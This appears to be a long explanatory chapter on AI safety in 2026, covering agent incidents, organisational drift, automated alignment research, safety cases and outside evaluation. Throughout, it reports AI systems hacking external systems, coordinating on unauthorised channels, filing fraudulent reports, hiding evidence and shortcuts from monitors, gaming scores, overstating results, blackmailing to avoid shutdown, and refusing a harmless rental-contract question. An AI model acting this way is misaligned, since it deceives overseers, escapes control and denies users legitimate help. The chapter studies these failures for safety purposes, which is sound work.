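Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that the July incident at Hugging Face showed no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Anthropic similarly reports that in its own four incidents, Claude kept to the exercises it had been given, in some cases tried to stop, and never coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what it had done. If hidden hostility is the main danger of later systems, people learned little about it from these failures.

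They do resemble another danger that MIRI has long described, in which an AI treats rules and people as obstacles to its task. When Anthropic's researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems under attack were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but still took offensive actions. At Hugging Face, the models did coordinate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and was organised on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

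Examples of deception are also becoming easier to find. METR now lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. In OpenAI's most recent published case, from 6 October, a model that was supposed to grade an evaluation tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. The same month, METR warned that AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. This means that q in the calculation above is rising, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety with each generation. People caught these attempts, so the stage in which AIs hide things badly does seem to exist, though nobody knows how long it will last.

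Anthropic has also tested whether minor cheating can lead to worse behavior. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had been able to earn rewards without doing the task. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Production models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that cheating in training can make a model willing to take long series of harmful actions, although such cheating is not the only cause of misalignment. This is the best evidence here for the third premise, because it links a small, common fault to a serious one and suggests that fixing the small one helps. It is weaker evidence about an AI that understands its situation well enough to behave differently when the stakes are real.

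### Who responded, and how fast

The companies changed their practices within weeks of finding the problems. OpenAI blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six cases, and the list had grown to 19 a month later. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run.

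Most of these are ordinary security measures, such as sealed networks, limited access and several layers of defence. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that computer security already has many of the tools for controlling AI, but the Medicare portal break-in fits badly with their view that risk arises mainly at deployment. The agent responsible was still under development inside OpenAI and lacked the safeguards of a public product. Nobody outside the company had adopted it, so slow adoption by hospitals and ministries could not have protected them.

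Governments have moved more slowly. Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the case for AI safety legislation that the government plans to introduce in 2027. Even if parliament acts in the first weeks of that year, more than six months will have passed since the breach. This may still be soon enough if legislators write the law for the systems of 2027 and later, since it doesn't have to cover the model that prompted it.

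### How organisations get used to warnings

A failure that people notice can still lose its force as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. In 1981 engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight. They analysed it and concluded that there was still a margin of safety, so the shuttle flew again. Over the following years they found more damage, but because the shuttles kept returning safely, the engineers came to treat damage as normal. In January 1986 a seal failed on a cold morning and seven people died. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It is hard to prevent because the engineers were mostly following the official procedure for deciding which risks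 were acceptable, and each decision shifted the standard a little.

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the pressures that move organisations towards accidents. An organisation can fail by running out of money, overloading its staff or having an accident. Managers push for efficiency and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures tend to move daily practice closer to the point where an accident happens, which is the hardest of the three limits to see. Extra safeguards can hide this drift. Someone who skips one check sees no bad result as long as the others work, so several people can each skip a different check until none are left.

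Parts of Anthropic's account resemble what Rasmussen described. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. The company also found that its security tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the incidents it disclosed in July, the outside partner's configuration was wrong.

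Dismissing a warning is often reasonable, which is part of the difficulty. In Anthropic's large search, a first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts. A closer review by Claude confirmed only the four already known incidents as serious, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts. Anyone reading that many transcripts would soon expect the next one to be harmless.

OpenAI's handling of the German wiki is closer to Vaughan's case. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company's agents used the site as a message board. Engadget reported that OpenAI did not disclose this because it resembled earlier cases. If resemblance is a reason not to report a failure, each case makes the next one easier to overlook, even though comparing new failures with old ones is sensible. When OpenAI announced a monitor that judges an agent's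 whole sequence of actions, Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised that the company did not already have one. He told Scientific American that such monitoring should be standard.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "we have become numb to all this," but he praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards. Anthropic has also resisted drift. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Both decisions slowed its work in a competitive market, and both came before the public incidents of the summer, so managers can resist drift. It is much less certain that they would do so for a year with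 a rival ahead of them.

### The adaptation period

Some dangers come from what other people do with a new capability. How well defenders can prepare for these depends partly on the adaptation period, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has argued that governments should use this period to prepare, because they cannot permanently stop a capability from spreading. Defenders who start when the capability appears will be ready in time if the period is at least as long as their preparations take. Gradual progress helps if it lengthens the period or gives defenders enough warning to start before the capability appears.

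In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The adaptation period for the class was therefore about two months. It may have been longer for the most dangerous uses, because Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Those safeguards extend the period until somebody defeats them or another developer offers similar abilities without them. OpenAI, which called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

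Two months is enough to fix many flaws in widely used software, but a hospital with old equipment and few technical staff may need far longer to install the fixes. Defenders also had less notice than they would have had if progress had followed the general trend. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

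Project Glasswing also shows that a deliberate adaptation period requires the developer to recognise the new capability before release, hold the model back while competitors advance, and choose whom to help first. Organisations outside the programme benefit little until the repairs reach the software they use. The period also protects them only from models that stay under their developer's control. Services Australia had no adaptation period because the agent reached its server while the model was still internal to its developer.

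## Using one generation of AI to make the next one safe

Anthropic's 2026 search for past misbehaviour relied on Claude to review millions of transcripts, far more than any human team could have read in time. The leading companies hope to extend this kind of help until AI does most of the work of making its successors safe. Safety research would then speed up along with everything else. But the research could go wrong without anyone noticing, because the people who rely on it may no longer be able to check it.

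### The plan the leading companies share

Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of AISI, and in 2026 co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, he described the strategy of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as he understands it. The companies train a model to have a good character. They use AI to supervise AI, so that supervision keeps up as the models get stronger. They also closely monitor what the models write and what happens inside them, and try to train away any bad behaviour they catch.

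The companies differ most in how they approach a model's character. Anthropic mainly explains its values to the model and adds a few fixed rules, while OpenAI writes many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people.

Each part is meant to compensate for failures in the others. Supervisors cannot check everything, so it helps if a model behaves well unsupervised, and monitoring is meant to catch problems if the character training fails. But AI models do much of the supervising and monitoring, so a flaw in their character could weaken all three parts at once. Irving thinks the combination could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will. In practice, weaker models have to supervise the training of stronger ones, whereas a company that already had a perfectly aligned superintelligence could, he says, use it to supervise the training of every earlier model.

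### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith calls the general strategy "AI for AI safety" and describes it as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the other, people use AI that is already safe to speed up safety progress, evaluate risks and restrain capability development, which lets them safely use more capable AI. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or hold it back. If AI speeds up capability research while a small number of humans still limits the pace of safety research, developers will probably soon build AI that is more capable than they can safely handle.

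Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. AI could also fix security flaws in software so that a rogue system can break into fewer computers, forecast what the next training run will produce, or help rivals design agreements that each side can verify.

All this work would ideally happen in what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", where AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but still can't disempower humanity, given the defences against them. Suppose AIs become that useful once their time horizon reaches one month, and become able to take over once it reaches eight months (both figures are invented). The horizon has to double three times, which takes a year if each doubling takes four months. If AI labour makes progress twice as fast, the sweet spot lasts only six months. If AI-built defences raise the takeover threshold to 32 months, the sweet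 spot lasts five doublings, or 20 months at the original pace. A slowdown is especially valuable during the sweet spot, because AI can do safety work in the extra time.

There may never be a period when AI is good enough to transform safety research but not good enough to take over, or the period may pass before anyone can use it. As of early 2024, according to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders thought that people should find ways to enhance their own intelligence before attempting alignment at all. Carlsmith replies that giving up AI labour now would mean giving up the most powerful tool available, though also the most dangerous one. He also grants that people have reason to distrust a plan to race towards dangerous capabilities and stop only at the last moment.

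### How a handover would go

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the process as a chain. People and many copies of one model, Agent N, study how to align the next, Agent N+1. They then combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the team that assesses Agent N+2. This works only if the first agent is trustworthy and each step is small enough that the current agent can handle the research for the next.

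At first, AI agents write code, run experiments and build test scenarios, while people choose the goals, check the research and decide what the results mean. The agents still make many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to describe an ambiguous transcript.

Later, AI agents propose new methods and new measures of success, review one another's work and draft the safety assessments. People read the results and decide where to spend money and computing power, much as a funding body would.

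In the last stage, AIs also decide how to train their successors. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, February 2026) uses "deference" for the point at which AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning the next systems, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. By then people could no longer stop the AIs if they turned out to be hostile.

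Greenblatt sets demanding conditions for this. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must accept correction and shutdown through an official channel. They must try as hard as a good human researcher would on work that nobody can check, and show sound judgement on questions where feedback is poor or absent. They must also stay this way through a decade or more of work, which thousands of copies running at perhaps 50 times human speed could do within months. As a rough standard, Greenblatt suggests the outcome should be as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers had done the work.

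Greenblatt would hand over to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability the job requires. More capable AIs are more likely to scheme and harder to supervise, and the weaker ones would already be fast. They could also take their time deciding whether to build something smarter. He guesses that if the handover starts well, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over other dangers. That figure leaves out much of the difficulty, because it assumes people have already met the conditions. He warns that a rushed handover would carry huge risks, and he would much prefer more time.

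A company can also use AI for alignment research without deferring to it. Carlsmith's goal in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People could keep reviewing its work and step in when they found a problem.

### When people can no longer tell good work from bad

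Irving expects a "phase shift" as AI passes human ability. Before the shift, people can usually recognise a bad answer, so training rewards good ones. After it, they can no longer reliably tell good answers from bad, and training may start to reward answers that only look good. All the evidence about how current methods behave comes from before the shift.

He gives an example from the game of Go. If a program trains for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. A human judge's ability is also fixed, so a model that trains against one for too long may learn to win approval instead of doing the task well.

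Good behaviour can also fail to carry over to a new kind of task. Around 2022, Irving's team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racism. When they then trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but wrote viciously racist poems. Irving thinks companies rely too much on generalisation, though he accepts that more capable models may generalise better. He notes that Claude Fable recently treated his question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

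Researchers have worked for years on "scalable oversight", methods that help people supervise AIs whose work they could not judge alone. In one method, debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this with human debaters arguing about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She fixed several ways for the dishonest side to win, but could not fix one. The dishonest debater could make a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one could ask why nobody could point to it. Irving says this problem of "obfuscated arguments" still has no good solution and could affect any method in which AIs explain their work to a weaker judge.

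The phase shift is a strong argument against relying on human approval to train superintelligence. It is a weaker argument against a handover to AIs at about human level, which Greenblatt proposes partly because people can supervise them more easily than superintelligent ones. If that handover went well, the AIs would face the same problem of checking smarter successors, but with more time to think about it than people have.

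### What AI researchers have achieved so far

AI already does some alignment research very well when a computer can score the result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem that imitates the supervision of superhuman AI. A small, weak model labels examples, and a stronger model has to learn from those imperfect labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

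(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

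The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others. The agents' methods also did not always work in new settings. The best one worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another successful method produced an improvement too small to distinguish from noise when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system.

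*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is a larger study of ten known faults, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five Claude agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to retrain small models and received scores on several tests, but one further test was hidden from them. For all ten faults, models retrained with the agents' top method did better on the hidden test than models that weren't retrained. The methods the team chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

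For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Anthropic also notes that the study did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

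Open-ended research has gone much worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) found a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

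Current agents are good at searching for a better score, but there is much less reason to trust them to decide what to measure or what a result means. A safety assessment depends heavily on those decisions. Overstating results is especially dangerous in a safety assessment, because the people who rely on it may have no other way to check its claims.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

The plan also depends on models keeping their good character in situations they weren't trained for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and the rate fell to 3% when the same responses included the ethical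 reasoning behind them.

The team then tried training material in which the user, not the AI, faces an ethical problem and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. Training on examples close to the test raised the test score but did not improve behaviour in separate audits. Documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude together with stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. The better-aligned models stayed better aligned through a later round of harmlessness training.

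This is good evidence that a model can learn something more general than a list of correct answers, but the experiments used older Claude models and fictional dilemmas. Bad behaviour can also spread beyond what a model was trained on. Irving describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators. He takes such results as a sign that a model's traits are linked, as people's are. Developers might use these links to carry good behaviour into more capable models, but heavy training could disturb them. Irving says researchers still understand them very poorly.

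What a model reads before alignment training also affects the result. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they studied first. Developers can use this to improve a model, but it also means that a training method that worked on one generation may produce different values in the next.

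### Why safety work is harder to grade

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. Some research, including much capability research, aims to raise a number such as a benchmark score. In ordinary science, people judge hypotheses by experiments and predictions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little more than think about whether an argument is right, and they have a much poorer record of getting answers right. Alignment research includes a good deal of ordinary science, but also conceptual questions, such as whether an AI's good behaviour in a test is evidence of how it would behave when it could take over.

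Other fields can be wrong for a while without serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a mistaken belief that an AI is safe might be discovered only after the AI has done irreversible harm.

AI's errors will probably be harder to find than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes would be too strange for a reviewer to think of. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

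Irving points out that companies have tried very hard to stop models from gaming their rewards, and that released models still do it. If such models also do the safety research, they could game the safety assessment too.

Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check. AI could do an enormous amount of experimental work on catching deception, understanding how training generalises and helping people judge arguments. People could then use the results to automate the conceptual work more safely. He adds that the difficulty of grading AI's work also slows capability research, and that companies will spend heavily to solve this problem because customers want AI that does difficult work properly.

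Companies have a commercial incentive to stop models from gaming their grading, but that incentive is weakest in the most dangerous cases. Greenblatt expects companies to fix faults that show up quickly in a product or in their own research. The remaining faults would appear only on long tasks that nobody can check, and a handover consists largely of such tasks.

Careful design can make cheating harder. Chen and colleagues never showed their agents any test examples, had another AI inspect the code, and made each agent describe its method before seeing the result. But for conceptual questions, nobody has a hidden test with known answers. Resolution hopes that mathematics can partly make up for this, since a computer can check a proof even when people cannot follow it. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but acknowledge that their theorems will describe simplified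 systems. A correct proof would therefore not show whether a real model resembles the one in the theorem.

### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

A supervisor that mistakes some kinds of bad behaviour for good will reward them in its successor. The flaw then grows or shrinks depending on whether the successor is worse or better at noticing it. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that start out sufficiently aligned, wise and competent make each generation more so. Irving also thinks such a basin may exist, but that there could be a bad one beside it.

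A simple made-up rule shows how this could work. Let eₙ be the share of situations in which generation n behaves badly, and let θ be the edge of the basin, with

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ² / θ.

Suppose θ is 10%. If the first generation behaves badly in 5% of situations, the next does so in 2.5% and the one after in about 0.6%. If the first generation does so in 12%, the next three do so in about 14%, 21% and 43%. The starting points differ by only seven percentage points, and the initial rise from 12% to 14% might look like measurement error. Real AI systems will not follow this formula, and nobody knows whether a basin exists or where its edge would be. But if one does exist, small improvements to the first trusted generation could matter far more than equal improvements later.

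Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten studies that all suggest the next agent is safe but share one mistaken assumption about how AIs work. In the earlier example, each independent test had a 50% chance of exposing a hostile AI, and ten clean results reduced the probability of hostility from 20% to about 0.02%. If there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a mistaken assumption that prevents them all from detecting hostility, ten clean results reduce that probability only to about 2.5%, which is roughly a hundred times higher. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it further.

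Using several AIs does not solve this by itself. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other's work, which should catch some errors that copies of one model would share. This cross-checking helps less if developers trained the models on similar data and rewarded them for pleasing similar judges. Even if no AI is scheming, Resolution's founders are not confident that automated alignment research will work in time.

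## Measuring how dangerous a system is and who sees the evidence

Before a company releases a new model or gives it safety research to do, someone has to decide that the model is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasons so that other people can examine them. Safety cases are much older than modern AI. After the oil platform Piper Alpha exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator write a safety case for its installation and submit it to a regulator. The burden would be on the operator to show that the platform was safe.

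A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left many of the hazards on its list unresolved, and that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without examining it properly. Most of the people involved assumed an aircraft with over 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

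### From test results to a claim about the future

A developer can use capability tests to argue that its model cannot cause a disaster, tests of conduct to argue that it could but would not try, and monitoring in use to argue that safeguards would stop it if it tried. All this evidence comes from the past, so the developer also needs a reason to think that the results will still hold next month, with new users, new tools and an updated model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers all of these, with sections on dangerous capabilities, alignment and monitoring, and a list of the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control.

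A capability test measures what testers managed to get a model to do, which may be less than it can do. The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A developer that tests with a poor harness can therefore approve a model that becomes dangerous once a customer builds a better harness.

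Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. By August 2026, Anthropic's models scored too near the top of its best tests of AI research ability for the results to tell them apart. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once a model passes every test of a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to do harm, and has to rely on the model's conduct and on monitoring.

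Clean test results cannot rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a share r of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when r is more than about 3/n. So 10,000 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in 3,300. A model given ten million tasks a day could still misbehave about 3,000 times daily. The calculation holds only if the test runs resemble real use. Models increasingly recognise tests, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

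Monitoring avoids this problem because it covers real use, but a broken monitor raises no alarms, and neither does a working one if the model behaves well. In August Anthropic disclosed that a gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and the company had to worsen a risk rating retroactively. An absence of alarms is good evidence only if someone has recently checked that the monitor works, for example by planting misconduct for it to find.

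The step from present models to future ones is the easiest to overlook. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion also applied to later models within a stated scope. This spares a company from writing a new case for every small update, but someone then has to notice when an update is too large for the old case to cover, and that person usually works for the company that wants to release it.

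### When the written reasoning stops being a guide

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it had AI systems review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating. The method depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing.

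Google found out by accident that training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

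The 61% is a fall in open discussion of shortcuts, which is all that a monitor reading the model's reasoning can count. The other two percentages measure how many of the shortcuts the model took would be missed by such a monitor. None of the three measures the total number of shortcuts, so the fall does not show that the model behaved better.

On a favourable reading, all the figures describe shortcuts the model took, over the same number of tasks. In that case, of every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model would have mentioned about 89 and left out 11. Afterwards it would have mentioned about 35 and left out 20. The penalty would have cut the total by 46%, but the monitor would have shown a fall of 61%, and the number of shortcuts it could not detect would have risen by about three quarters. If the 61% also includes shortcuts that the model discussed and then rejected, the total number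 of shortcuts taken may not have fallen at all.

Google gives this episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The rule is sensible, but an outsider cannot tell from a model's answers whether its developer has followed it. Reasoning that shows nothing wrong could come from a well-behaved model or from one that has learned not to mention certain things. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how the company trained the model. In 2025, METR sought this kind of information with an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading, but they were still the company's statements about itself.

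### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, was based on much closer access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangements. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

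The public part of METR's argument relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or to 3. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Researchers at Anthropic also told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make major contributions to model training on its own, which it cannot do yet.

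The acceleration is easy to miss without inside data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Data on the internal models makes that reading untenable. It also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

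Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and state whether its findings depended on it. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted these confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster. Readers therefore learn that METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but they do not learn how METR looked for one.

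This matters more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. If the evidence had been clear, a trusted evaluator's conclusion might have been nearly as good as the data, but other experts might have interpreted this evidence differently, and nobody outside can find out whether they would have.

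Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That division is among the most useful things an outsider could know, since the plan to use AI for safety depends on it. The episode shows that an evaluator who works by invitation can lose a line of inquiry at any time, but it does not show that Anthropic had something to hide.

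### What the August report left out

Anthropic had already assessed itself in a 186-page risk report in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relays the company's public claim that AI was making research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version expressed less certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up factor of just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

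The public statement accurately reported the central estimate, but "not yet" suggests a margin, and no measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-accelerated progress met, based on expected progress. An early warning is meant to precede the danger, so a company can be right that today's risk is low and still give the warning too late.

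METR had been harsher about the company's previous report, from February, concluding in May that it did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a survey of how employees used the models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

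A developer's self-assessment is still valuable because nobody else knows where to look. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes the August report for revealing alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose, provided that the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it". Admitting some faults is evidence of honesty, but it does not show that the company has disclosed them all.

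An outside reviewer who sees both versions of a document can partly solve this. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and later a revised text. METR (2026) promised to publish an updated review if changes in the final public version affected its opinion. In 2025 METR had judged that the redactions in the pilot report were justified on balance, and acknowledged that its methods at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

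### Who should do the checking

The possible assessors differ in what they can see and in what they can afford to say.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Skill | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Fullest | Weakest | High, with inside knowledge | The employer decides |
| An auditor the developer pays | Set by contract | Weak if the developer can replace it | Strong on procedure, uneven on AI | Usually set by contract |
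| An unpaid evaluator such as METR | Wide at best, but revocable | No fee, but it needs continued access | High, with few staff | Broad, subject to redaction |
| A government tester | Set by agreement or law | No commercial stake, but political pressure | Depends on recruitment | Depends on agreement or law |

Who pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal,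 and the factories polluted less. Rechecking would be harder in AI because a model's aims are much harder to measure than a chimney's emissions, but auditors chosen and paid by AI companies would have the same financial incentive to report favorable results.

METR avoids the fee but has other ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is neither independent nor large enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. According to Bot Mutiny, a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

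The charge about authority is correct. METR has partly answered the charge about independence by repeatedly criticising Anthropic in public and still gaining deeper access. But METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, so it may not be able to keep doing this. METR has also gone beyond reading reports. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

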